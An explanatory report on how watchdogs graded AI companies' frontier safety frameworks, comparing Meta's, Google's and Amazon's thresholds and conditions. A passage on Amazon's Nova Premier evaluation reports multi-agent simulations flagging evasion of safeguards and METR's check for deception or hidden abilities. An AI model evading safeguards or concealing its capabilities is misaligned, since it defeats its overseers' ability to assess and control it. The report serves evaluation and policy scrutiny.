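# The Midas Project's assessments of AI companies' frontier safety frameworks

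## What the companies promised in Seoul and how The Midas Project graded them

The Midas Project is an American watchdog nonprofit that monitors AI companies and publicly presses them to keep their safety promises. Led by executive director Tyler Johnston, it started in early 2024, is funded by donations, and relies mostly on unpaid volunteers for its campaigns. In February 2025 the group published the Seoul Commitment Tracker, a report card on sixteen companies that had promised at a May 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them.

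Johnston also commented on Meta's and Google's frameworks when they came out, and later wrote a long article on Anthropic's. His complaints are mostly about whether the wording makes clear exactly what a company has committed to do, and whether an outsider could tell if it had failed.

### How a safety framework works

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the idea of a frontier safety framework dates from 2023, when METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, proposed it and a first company tried it out. Under the usual design, a company tests a model for a dangerous ability. If the results reach a threshold, a level of capability or risk set in advance, the company adds safeguards. Some of these protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy and run. Others limit what users can get the model to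 do. If the company cannot put adequate safeguards in place, it holds back the release or stops work on the model.

In OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the High threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it can give "novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. The Critical threshold is higher and covers models that could, for instance, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI requires safeguards for these models during development too, whether or not it plans to release them.

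If the tests don't draw out everything a model can do, the company may not realize that the model has already passed a threshold. And if the threshold is loosely worded, honest people can disagree about whether the same test results show that the model has reached it.

### The Seoul text

The UK government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* on 21 May 2024. The sixteen original signatories included Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Chinese company Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in France on 10 February 2025. The government added more organisations on 7 February 2025, but The Midas Project graded only the original sixteen.

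AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an online archive of AI governance documents, gives the full text in eight numbered paragraphs. The signatories promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models throughout each model's life, including before deployment. They also promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how they chose each threshold, and give specific examples of what would count. They would also say how they would find and apply safeguards to keep risks within those thresholds. In the strongest promise, each company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot bring the risk below the threshold.

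The remaining paragraphs cover accountability. The companies agreed to keep investing in their methods, to assign roles and resources for carrying out the policy, and to be open with the public about how they do so, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. A closing note adds a rule that matters a great deal for the grades: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

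The signatories called the commitments voluntary, and the text sets no penalty for breaking them and appoints nobody to judge compliance. A company may go ahead if it judges for itself that the remaining risk is below the threshold. It must explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in checking its adherence, so it could presumably comply by explaining that nobody does. It may also change its approach later if it tells the public and gives reasons.

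Even so, one commentator on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, was tempted to call the text the best possible commitment short of every company adopting a specific policy. The commentator also complained that people only looked at whether a company had a safety plan, and that almost nobody read the existing frameworks or checked whether companies followed them. A report card on the frameworks' contents was one way to address this complaint.

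### The grades

The Midas Project published its tracker on the day of the deadline. It assessed each company's progress on what it called "five key components" of the promise. The Seoul text has eight paragraphs under three outcomes, so the five components are The Midas Project's own selection or regrouping. It gave each company a letter grade and, separately, judged the promise fulfilled, partly fulfilled, or unfulfilled.

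The Midas Project (2025) reported in a press release of 19 February that Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. Ten of the sixteen companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had failed to publicly fulfil every component of the commitment. It also said that the thresholds were vague and did not cover enough across all the companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

The grade and the verdict evidently measure different things. Ten companies fell short on at least one component, so six did not, yet none of those six scored above a B-. A company could meet every component and still get a mediocre grade, because The Midas Project also judged how well the company had met them.

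The release included some praise. Many of the companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had addressed the serious risks that safety experts warn about: misuse for biological weapons and cyberattacks, models that act autonomously, and deceptive alignment, where a model appears to share its developers' goals when observed but secretly pursues others. Johnston called the Seoul commitments "an extraordinary step forward" and said it was time to follow through. His colleague Jimmy Pham was blunter, and wanted governments and civil society to make sure that companies do not profit from the reputation a safety promise brings without keeping the promise.

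The release named only a few companies individually. The table below shows what it said about each signatory. In December 2025, METR checked every published framework for nine elements, such as thresholds, safeguards and conditions for halting, and the right-hand column shows how many METR judged each signatory's framework to include. These counts did not affect the grades.

| Signatory | The Midas Project, February 2025 | Elements found by METR, December 2025 |
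|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B-, the highest grade | 9 of 9 |
| Google | Credited for addressing serious risks | 9 of 9 |
| OpenAI | Credited for addressing serious risks; thresholds vague | 9 of 9 |
| Microsoft | Thresholds vague | 9 of 9 |
| Meta | Short of at least one component | 9 of 9 |
| G42 | Not named | 9 of 9 |
| Amazon | Not named | 8 of 9 |
| xAI | Short of at least one component | 6 of 9 |
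| Naver | Not named | 5 of 9 |
| Cohere | Not named | 4 of 9 |
| Mistral AI | Short of at least one component | No framework listed |
| IBM, Inflection AI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai | Not named | No framework listed |

The evidence supports the count of ten fairly well. Six signatories are missing from METR's list of published frameworks in both its March 2025 edition, weeks after the deadline, and its December edition. They count toward the ten because they had promised to publish a framework. Meta and xAI bring the total to eight. Cohere and Naver are the most likely candidates for the other two, since METR found no capability thresholds in either company's text, but that is a guess from METR's table, and The Midas Project did not name them in the release.

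Six companies had no document and six companies received Fs, but these may not be the same six. The Midas Project did not say in the release which companies received Fs, and a company could also have received one for a bad document.

Meta is the awkward case. METR found all nine elements in Meta's framework; The Midas Project counted Meta among the companies that fell short. Both can be right. METR was recording whether a framework contains, say, a condition for halting development. The Midas Project was asking whether companies had lived up to each component "as described" in Seoul, and a condition with a large enough exception attached might satisfy METR's check and fail The Midas Project's. (Johnston had already asked whether policies with disclaimers like Meta's and Google's fulfil a commitment at all.)

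### What a letter grade is worth

Johnston told readers not to take the grades too seriously and to think of them as "one opinionated take". That is about right, because a single letter combines two separate things, the quality of the commitments as written and, where he had evidence, how the company carried them out. Neither the press release nor The Midas Project's home page gives weights for the five components or a rule for turning them into a letter. Readers therefore cannot tell what Anthropic would have had to change to get a B instead of a B-, or whether its grade reflects its text or its conduct.

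By contrast, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, another organisation that rates AI companies, assessed twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries. The weights are also a matter of opinion, but a company that dislikes its result can dispute a particular criterion or argue that it counts for too much.

The Midas Project is also openly an advocacy group. When it finds backtracking or weak controls, it publicly presses for corrective action and mobilises employees and customers. That doesn't make its grades wrong, but it is a reason to compare them with another grader's. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported on the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, another campaigning nonprofit. Its panel of reviewers placed Anthropic first with only a C+, gave OpenAI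 and Google DeepMind a C each, and failed xAI and Mistral. These grades came seventeen months after The Midas Project's grades of February 2025 and cannot confirm them, because both the models and the policies had changed by then. Still, both sets of graders ranked Anthropic first, and neither rated it highly.

The report card can support a rough ordering of the companies by one informed reader and a count of missing documents that anyone can check. It cannot show that a company with a B- is safe, or how much safer it is than a company with a D. Still, the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, cites the tracker in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

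### Are the thresholds really vague?

This was the only criticism that The Midas Project made of every company. The signatories had agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, and without that assessment nothing can trigger their promise to halt.

The wording that METR collected mostly supports the criticism, though some of it comes from revisions made after the grading. OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons is among the more careful ones. It specifies who receives the help and compares that help with the tools available in 2021. But whether a model reaches the threshold depends on whether the help is "meaningful". G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, sets one threshold at the point where a model's capabilities "could facilitate biological security threats", which a search engine might reach if the wording is taken literally. Microsoft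 deliberately uses qualitative thresholds, arguing that they offer flexibility while understanding of the risks is still at an early stage. xAI, unusually, relies heavily on numbers, but describes them as thresholds that it "may utilize".

The frameworks also vary in the risks they cover. METR found five areas of risk in Google DeepMind's framework, including manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend). G42's covers two, biological threats and cyberattacks. Cohere's addresses problems such as malware, insecure code and discriminatory outputs, rather than the severe risks the signatories had in mind in Seoul.

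*The current state of RSPs*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers a reasonable defence of the companies. It uses "RSP", short for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as a general name for frameworks of this kind. The post agrees that the thresholds are high-level and that companies have not turned them into anything testable, but attributes this to the difficulty of determining which safety practices are necessary and sufficient.

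The author proposes a test of good drafting, named after the AI researcher Yann LeCun. In the test, a rival company adopts a copy of your framework as binding policy and hands it to someone who thinks worries about advanced AI are mostly nonsense. The framework passes if you would still expect the rival to behave safely, or at least to fail in a way everyone could see. The author thinks nobody knows how to write a framework that passes unless it is extremely conservative.

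That is a partial excuse, but it does not explain why a company would leave out explanations and examples it had agreed to supply, since those require no scientific breakthrough. The second half of the LeCun test is about failing visibly, and a company could do much to meet it by letting outsiders audit its compliance. The author noted that strong audits of this kind had yet to appear.

### Johnston's two theories

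On the day of the deadline, Johnston wrote that compliance and quality were both much worse than he had hoped. He contrasted this with two accounts of how voluntary frameworks might do some good even though no one can enforce them.

One is competition. Companies want talented staff and public trust, so each tries to outdo the others on safety and standards rise, which people in the field call a race to the top. Johnston saw little urgency or rigour in what the companies had published. A single deadline is early to judge by, and he said he hoped this would change as more powerful AI came closer and companies felt more need to prove themselves. So far, the evidence has gone against that hope. Axios reported in July 2026 that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause if their systems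 approached specified danger thresholds. All four are among the highest-ranked companies in the institute's index, and the commitment to pause, which would burden them most, is close to the central one in the Seoul text.

On the other account, companies use the frameworks to try out different safety practices, and lawmakers later write the best ones into law. This works only if the companies try different things, and Johnston observed that they mostly hadn't. The frameworks differed chiefly in "how vague they can be while claiming to manage risks", so lawmakers can learn little from the differences.

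Nevertheless, new legislation increasingly relies on the frameworks to hold companies to account, as Stelling and colleagues observe. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and to describe the thresholds they use. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further on the point that bothered Johnston. According to METR's extracts, companies that sign it must define tiers of risk that "are measurable". Lawmakers adopted the form of the frameworks before the companies had produced a good one. California still lets developers choose their own thresholds, so a company could make its legal duty easy to meet by wording them loosely.

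## Meta's and Google's frameworks: promises with conditions attached

Johnston's complaint about loose wording is easiest to test on two sentences, one from Meta and one from Google, published a day apart in the week before the Paris summit. In each, the company promises a safeguard but attaches a condition.

### How Meta's framework works

In its Frontier AI Framework, Meta (2025) starts from six catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent. Three concern cybersecurity: an automated break-in at a well-defended company, the automated discovery and use of unknown flaws in popular software before anyone can fix them, and fraud that does widespread economic damage. The other three concern chemical and biological weapons, and range from small groups with little skill getting known weapons to well-funded experts developing new ones.

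For each outcome, Meta describes at least one threat scenario, which is an essential part of how someone could cause that outcome. In the software scenario, for example, a model finds and exploits flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more, and does so quickly or for much less than the black market price. Testers first check whether a model has the abilities a scenario requires. If it does, they test whether it could carry out the scenario.

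Meta then assigns the model to one of three levels. A moderate model would not significantly help anyone carry out a scenario, and Meta can release it. A high model would help significantly, though not enough to make the scenario possible. Meta promises not to release it and to work on reducing the risk to moderate. A model is critical if it would "uniquely enable" at least one scenario and Meta cannot remove the risk in the setting where it plans to deploy the model. In that case Meta promises to stop development until it finds adequate safeguards. Meta sets no numerical thresholds between the levels because it considers the science of testing too immature. Instead, experts deliberate and senior managers approve the result.

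Meta says a model "uniquely" enables a scenario if the scenario would not occur without that particular model. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, asked in its commentary *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025) what happens if another company's model, or a small group of human experts, could do the same. Read literally, Meta's definition would not cover the model in either case.

The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz worried in particular that Meta might point to a danger in a rival's closed model as grounds for openly releasing a similar one. Meta intends to keep releasing its models' weights for anyone to download. The rival could still block users or withdraw its model, but Meta could do neither, because nobody can recall weights once they are released.

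Aidan O'Gara, an AI safety researcher, found nearly the opposite problem in the same text. Meta counts an outcome only if it is currently impossible at that scale, for that kind of attacker, or at that cost. But people have already made biological weapons, so any saving of time or money makes some attack possible on a budget that used to be too small. On this reading, almost any significant help would make a model critical, and no models would fall into the high level. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Meta intended a very high or a very low bar for stopping development.

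If Meta rated a model critical, it would pause and look for other barriers between the scenario and the catastrophe. If it found any, it would add them to the framework as new scenarios and could then lower the model's rating to high. That is reasonable if the barriers last. Mowshowitz objected that Meta should ask which barriers will last, since it plans to release models it cannot take back.

### "Commercially practicable"

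Johnston objected to Meta's promise that, for a critical model, it will limit access strictly to a small number of experts and protect the model against hacking and theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". He thought the promise depended almost entirely on the words "commercially practicable". With a disclaimer like that, he asked, why not publicly commit to writing million-dollar checks to anyone who wants one? He took Meta to be promising protection only when it suited the company, as it would decide without the promise.

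A reader can check this by comparing what Meta would have to do to break the promise with and without the condition.

| What Meta does with a critical model | Without the condition | As published |
|---|---|---|
| Gives hundreds of employees access | Broken | Broken, since the condition most naturally applies only to the protections |
| Omits a protection that nobody knows how to build | Arguably broken | Kept |
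| Omits a protection that works but would be very costly | Broken | Kept, if Meta judges the cost impracticable |
| Omits a protection that is cheap and works | Broken | Broken, but the proof may be in Meta's internal records |

The technical half of the condition is hard to object to, because no company can promise the impossible. The commercial half matters more. Meta defines thirteen terms in an appendix but not "commercially practicable", and it does not appoint anyone outside the company to decide what is practicable.

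Johnston exaggerates a little. A safeguard can be practicable without being profitable, and a company of Meta's size would struggle to argue that it could not afford a routine safeguard. But any argument over an expensive one would depend on costs that only Meta can see.

He could have added that Meta attaches no such condition one level down. It unconditionally promises protections against hacking and theft for a high-risk model, so the more dangerous critical-risk model gets the weaker promise. Meta doesn't explain why, but it may have reasoned that a critical-risk model would attract hostile governments, and that nobody can promise to keep them out at any price.

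The condition of commercial practicability does not apply to Meta's promises to withhold a high-risk model or to stop work on a critical-risk one. O'Gara was very happy to see the framework and called it a meaningfully stronger commitment against deploying dangerous models than he had expected from Meta. The Center for AI Policy found it refreshing that a company known for promoting open models had admitted that some might be too dangerous to release. Their praise concerned whether Meta would release a dangerous model, so it is compatible with Johnston's criticism of how Meta would guard one.

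### Google's condition

Google DeepMind (2025) published version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 4 February. The company calls its thresholds "critical capability levels" and recommends a security level for the weights of models that reach each one.

Johnston quoted the introduction to Google's framework, in which Google described certain safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole. Google added that its own adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

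Suppose a Google model reaches a critical level and Google secures the weights less well than it recommends. Google would otherwise be breaking its plan, but the condition lets it defend its conduct by pointing to companies that have done less. Google could have invoked the condition from the first day, because several Seoul signatories had published no framework at all.

Google also left open how many companies would have to act and how similar their protocols would have to be. It wrote only that adoption "may depend" on the others, so it did not promise to go ahead even if all of them did. It is hard to think of anything Google could do about security that would clearly break this promise.

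Johnston treated the two conditions as a pair, but the reasons behind them differ. Meta's condition is based on the cost of security to the company, while Google's is based on a collective-action problem, in which everyone would gain if all of them acted but each has reason to hold back if it would be acting alone. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models and only one pays for strong security. Thieves can still steal the other's model, so the public is barely safer, and the careful company has spent money and time that its competitor saved. If every rival adopted strong security, Google's reason for holding back would disappear, but Meta's would remain.

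Mowshowitz praised Google for saying that everyone needs to do this. He compared the situation to a stag hunt, a game theory example in which the hunters catch the stag only if all of them take part. Each hunter does best by joining in if he is confident the others will.

That is a fair description of the problem, but it also shows that Google's sentence lacks the assurance hunters in this position need from one another. Google could have offered some by naming the companies it had in mind and promising a particular level of security once they matched it. Instead it warned its rivals that it might not take part, and didn't say whether it would if they did. If every company copied the sentence, each could wait for the others indefinitely.

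Google's condition is better than Meta's in one respect. Outsiders can read what rival companies have published, so they can at least partly check whether the condition has been met.

### Does a conditional promise fulfil the Seoul commitments?

Johnston thought it was good that companies were stating their intentions publicly in these documents, and he thought doing so might help turn the standards into binding rules. But he did not consider a statement of intent to be a commitment. He asked sarcastically whether he had missed language in the Seoul text that let companies abandon their promises if others were doing worse or if keeping them was bad for business.

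He had not missed any. The text makes no exception for cost or competitors' actions, even in the pledge to hold back a model that is too dangerous. Its allowance for commercial secrets could justify not disclosing a safeguard, but not going without one.

Several of the other promises are weaker than Johnston's question implies. As reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, they require companies to "articulate" how they will choose and apply safeguards, including robust security for unreleased weights, and to set out the processes they "intend to follow". A company can therefore keep these promises by publishing hedged intentions.

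Both documents count as frameworks, but Johnston's doubt is justified on a narrower point. Neither company's condition releases it from the Seoul pledge to hold back. Google's condition comes closer to conflicting with that pledge, because Google could cite it while continuing to develop or deploy a model with weaker protection. Meta would already have stopped work on a critical model, although stopping work does not prevent theft of the weights.

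Johnston asked whether the documents were closer to the safeguards that Anthropic had described in advance, but not committed to, for a more dangerous tier of models. If so, he had no objection and asked only that the companies label them that way.

Neither Meta nor Google appears to have answered him publicly. Both have since rewritten their frameworks.

### What became of Meta's condition

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the original in April 2026, keeps the condition "commercially practicable" and, if anything, applies it more broadly. In 2025, Meta promised to limit access to a critical model to a small number of experts, and the condition applied only to the protections against theft. The corresponding entry in the new framework promises "heightened access controls" to prevent theft and tampering, and the condition applies to those controls. Giving hundreds of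 employees access would have broken the old promise but might not break the new one.

Meta also changed the instruction for critical models from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and for high models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The change is smaller than it sounds, since Meta could already proceed in 2025 once it had reduced the risk enough. But the old default was to halt, and that requirement was easy to understand. In July 2026 Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) described a case where Meta applied the new rule. The model reached the high level before safeguards, and Meta released it after judging that its safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate or lower.

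Elsewhere the new text is clearly better. For most purposes Meta has replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute", and a model now needs only to be a material factor in a scenario. Meta also asks whether an attacker could already achieve the outcome without general-purpose AI, so it can no longer dismiss a danger because a rival's model poses it too. These changes address most of the Center for AI Policy's objection and much of Mowshowitz's. Part of the old approach remains in the appendix, where Meta describes studies that compare people using its model with a control group that has access to "existing AI models".

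Meta has added numbers as well. In cybersecurity, testers give the model ten attempts at simple hacking challenges. If its chance of succeeding at least once is below 75 percent in every category, Meta rates the model moderate or lower. If it reaches 75 percent in any category, Meta treats it as high until testers have tried it on harder and more realistic tasks. An outsider with access to the model could repeat the first part of this test, which nobody could have done with the 2025 text.

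Meta's example of an acceptable result on a test of dangerous biology questions is precise but weak. The model would refuse or answer safely at least 80 percent of the time, or at least 40 percent when testers use a typical set of techniques for getting around the safeguards. A model could therefore answer up to 60 percent of the questions unsafely when testers use those techniques and still pass.

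Meta (2026) called its new framework "significantly updated and more rigorous" in an accompanying post, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*. That is mostly fair for the thresholds and the testing, but the sentence Johnston picked out has become looser.

### What became of Google's condition

In version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google removed the warning that its adoption of the protocols might depend on other companies. It wrote instead that certain safeguards are "most effective when adopted by industry as a whole", an observation that reserves no right to opt out.

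Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, keeps the rules for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, which again allow comparisons with rivals. When a model reaches a critical level, Google can either apply the security it recommends for that level or judge that its existing security is adequate, for example because it matches or exceeds the security of other models with similar capabilities. When assessing a release, Google may also consider whether comparable public models have few safeguards, in which case its own model would add little risk.

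This argument has some force, because securing a model achieves less if anyone can already download an equally dangerous one. But Google does not specify which other models set the standard, and a company that needs only to match its competitors has no fixed minimum level of security. If two companies both reason this way, each can cite the other's weak security to defend its own.

The revision is still an improvement. What Google's rivals do now affects only how much protection a particular model needs, no longer whether Google follows the framework at all, and Google must make an assessment before it accepts less protection. But for models that could fully automate the work of its AI researchers, Google still insists that the whole field must adopt the recommended security. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, also judged the latest version better than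 the previous one, but found that it still relied on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

### Can California enforce the promises?

When the Center for AI Policy commented on Meta's framework in February 2025, it complained that nothing in the United States required the company to keep its own safety promises. California's Senate Bill 53 changed that later that year. The law covers AI developers with annual revenues of at least $500 million, according to *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A developer that fails to comply with its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The state's Attorney General can sue a company, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains.

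A published framework is therefore now enforceable against the company that wrote it. The penalty is small, at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Companies also may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they are complying, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith.

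But the Attorney General has to enforce the promise as the company worded it. If Meta left a critical model poorly protected, it could reply that better protection was not commercially practicable. Google could reply that it had assessed its security and found it as good as its competitors'. To win, the state would have to show that the protection was practicable, or that Google's assessment was missing or unsound. That is harder than proving that a company skipped a safeguard it had promised outright. A lawsuit would at least put pressure on the company to produce evidence for its excuse, which neither Meta nor Google was legally required to do when Johnston raised the question.

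## Amazon's framework: every component present, quality in dispute

In its Frontier Model Safety Framework of February 2025, Amazon promised not to deploy a model that exceeds its risk thresholds without "appropriate safeguards in place". It did not attach Meta's condition about cost or Google's condition about competitors. The strength of the promise depends on how clearly Amazon describes the thresholds and on who decides whether a safeguard is appropriate.

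A copy of the Seoul Commitment Tracker marks Amazon's promise as "fulfilled", so Amazon was presumably one of the six companies that The Midas Project did not count as falling short in February 2025. But the group also found every company's thresholds vague. The available sources contain no letter grade for Amazon and no comment specific to the company.

### How the framework works

Amazon sets one threshold for each of three risks. A model crosses the weapons threshold if it could guide someone without expertise through making and using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It crosses the hacking threshold if it would let a moderately skilled person, such as someone with undergraduate-level knowledge of the subject, find valuable new software flaws and automate attacks on them. It crosses the AI research threshold if it could replace human researchers and fully automate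 the creation of models that pose severe risks.

Amazon first runs a "maximal capability evaluation" to find the most a model can do in each area. If the model reaches a threshold, a second evaluation tests whether the added safeguards are adequate. Amazon tests models during training, before release, and before any major update that could make them meaningfully more capable.

Amazon's framework uses automated benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks, and red teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. It also lists uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model than without it.

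Amazon makes it harder for users to draw out a dangerous ability by, for example, removing risky material from the training data and screening both prompts and answers. It is unusually specific about how it protects the model's weights, naming its encryption standards and requiring staff to log in with hardware security tokens. But these are current practices, which Amazon describes in an appendix as the baseline for more advanced security that it is still developing for models at the thresholds. It gives very little detail about what it would add for a dangerous model.

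Amazon makes every decision in this process itself. The testing team reports a crossed threshold to the company's lawyers, the chief security officer and the senior vice president responsible for developing the model. Senior leaders then approve the safeguards and decide whether to release the model. Amazon does promise to publish information about its safety evaluation when it launches a model, so outsiders can check that information after the decision.

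The framework also promises less than the Seoul pledge, because it rules out only deploying a dangerous model, not developing one. This matters most for the AI research threshold, since a company could use a model to automate its own research without releasing it. The omission is hard to reconcile with a "fulfilled" verdict, unless The Midas Project did not treat stopping development as a separate component, or accepted Amazon's general statement that the framework is consistent with the Seoul commitments.

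### Could an outsider tell that a model had crossed a threshold?

A model meets Amazon's weapons threshold if it can teach a user interactively, as well as an expert could, and gives "material uplift" compared with the research and tools that the public already has. The uplift must be enough for a "non-subject matter expert" to make and use one of these weapons "reliably".

An outsider could test parts of this. Specialists can judge whether a model's answers are as good as an expert's, and Amazon explains that researchers can measure uplift by comparing people who have the model with people who don't. But Amazon doesn't say how large a difference counts as "material".

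Two evaluators could apply Amazon's words correctly and still disagree about the same result. Suppose that 5 percent of novices complete a set of harmless stand-in laboratory tasks using a search engine, and 15 percent do so using the model. One evaluator could call the threefold improvement material, while another could reply that novices cannot "reliably" produce anything if 85 percent of them fail.

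The baseline is also unclear. Amazon gives internet search as an example of an existing tool, but if existing tools also include rival chatbots, the threshold rises whenever a rival releases a better one. Critics found the same problem in Meta's phrase "uniquely enable". A "non-subject matter expert" could also be either a school leaver or a chemist with a doctorate in an unrelated specialty.

No responsible company would let novices try to build a real weapon, so Amazon has to use substitute tests. It promises tests "as closely correlated to the Critical Capability Thresholds as possible", but doesn't say what result on any test would count as crossing a threshold. An outsider who saw all the results could recognize a model far below the threshold, and probably one far above it. For anything in between, the outsider would have to rely on Amazon's judgment. This is one reading of the text,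 and The Midas Project may have had other reasons for calling the thresholds vague.

The AI research threshold is clearer, but a model would reach it very late. A model that did nine-tenths of the research, with a few people doing the rest, would not be "fully automating" the work, but it could already greatly speed up the development of dangerous models.

### The Nova Premier evaluation

In July 2025 Amazon published the results of applying the framework to Nova Premier, then its most capable model for handling text, images and video. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the model was safe for public release. Amazon employees wrote the whole paper, but two outside organisations checked parts of the work.

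Nova Premier correctly answered 84 percent of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology and 66 percent in chemistry, only two and three percentage points more than its predecessor, Nova Pro. The gains were larger on tests closer to practical laboratory work. The score rose from 34 to 48 percent on a test that asked for the right correction to an error planted in a laboratory procedure, and from 10 to 23 percent on a harder test of the same skill without multiple-choice answers.

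Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, then chose 120 prompts about biology and had three experts score the model's answers. Nova Premier refused 17 percent of the prompts, partly deflected another 18 percent, and answered the remaining 78 directly. The experts had marked 44 of those 78 as ones it definitely should not answer. Its direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed a capability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological weapons.

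That is less reassuring than Amazon's overall conclusion. The model already had something an attacker would need, and Amazon did not specify what further result would have been sufficient. The experts also graded the answers, but nobody measured whether novices did better with the model than without it, which is what the threshold concerns. Krishna and colleagues acknowledged that the analysis was limited and exploratory, and said Amazon would test future models more rigorously.

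Nova Premier outperformed Nova Pro on cybersecurity knowledge but not on forty practice hacking challenges. Amazon's own security teams tried to get it to write malware that would evade detection and to find serious flaws in old versions of open-source software. The teams reported that the model or its content filters deflected such attempts. Krishna and colleagues named no outside reviewer for the cybersecurity evaluation.

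The filters make the hacking results harder to interpret. In one challenge, the model worked out how to attack the system, but the filters stopped it before it wrote working code. This suggests the filters work, but a maximal capability evaluation is supposed to find the limits of the model itself, which anyone who stole the weights could run without Amazon's filters.

Amazon tested the model on AI research with open-ended engineering tasks, such as repairing a damaged language model. METR, which had also given Amazon feedback on the framework while it was being written, reviewed the records of six tasks and found that every solution either did not work or was clearly worse than the reference solution.

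Amazon also ran 100 simulations in which several copies of the model worked toward a complex goal. Automated judges flagged behaviour such as using tools unsafely or evading safeguards in 56 percent of the scenarios, compared with 33 percent for Nova Pro. Amazon reviewed these cases and decided that none crossed a threshold.

METR agreed that Nova Premier had not crossed the research threshold, and saw no sign of sabotage or strategic deception in the records. But it noted that the filters had been on during the simulations, and recommended repeating some tests without them to make sure the model was not hiding abilities. Even so, Amazon's conclusion about AI research is the best supported of the three, because an outside group checked it and because a model that could not reliably finish individual tasks was far from replacing researchers. The conclusion about biological weapons is harder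 to assess, because the model was evidently closer to the threshold, which Amazon had not defined precisely.

### Why a complete framework can score 18 percent

SaferAI first published its comparison of twelve frameworks in December 2025 and has since revised it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) takes its 65 criteria from an earlier paper by Campos and colleagues. It uses a demanding standard because regulators and investors may expect the same assurance from AI companies as from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

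Each framework gets a score from 0 to 100 percent on every criterion. The score is 0 if the framework doesn't mention a practice, 25 if it addresses the practice partially and with little detail, 50 if the coverage is moderately good, and 100 if it is exemplary. A promise that a company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may". The four main areas count equally in the total.

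| Area | Amazon | Meta | Anthropic | Median of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 11% | 23% | 26% | 16% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 16% | 27% | 21% | 17% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 23% | 20% | 41% | 21% |
| Governance | 21% | 15% | 49% | 20% |
| Overall | 18% | 21% | 34% | 18% |

A framework that addressed all 65 criteria partially, with little detail, would score 25 percent on each and 25 percent overall. That score would look like a failure, but it would rank third among the twelve companies, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. A framework that matched the best score any company achieved on each criterion would reach only 54 percent.

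On a checklist of the promised components, for example, Amazon gets credit for having thresholds. Stelling and colleagues also looked for the maximum risk a company would accept, measurable signs that a model was approaching it, a measurable standard for the safeguards, and reasons to believe that meeting this standard would keep the risk low enough. A measurable standard might be that attempts to get around the safeguards succeed less than 1 percent of the time. No company scored above 10 percent for setting such standards.

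Amazon did much better where it could draw on its experience as a cloud computing company. It scored 74 percent for protecting model weights, the highest of the twelve, because it gave nearly three pages of detail. Most of that detail describes its existing security, so the score is generous as a measure of how well Amazon explains what it would do to protect a dangerous model. Amazon also scored 75 percent for its procedure for deciding whether to release a model, but 0 percent for internal auditing.

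### Where the two assessments disagree

The Midas Project and SaferAI both ranked Anthropic first, although SaferAI scored Anthropic's May 2025 framework, a newer version than the one The Midas Project had graded. They differ on Amazon and Meta. The Midas Project marked Amazon's promise as fulfilled and counted Meta among the companies that fell short, while SaferAI scored Meta three points higher than Amazon.

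Meta gained most of its advantage in SaferAI's scores by describing in detail how someone could use a model to cause a catastrophe. It also scored 50 percent for its commitment to stop development when safeguards are inadequate, the most demanding Seoul promise, while Amazon scored at most 25 percent. The Midas Project, by contrast, marked Meta down.

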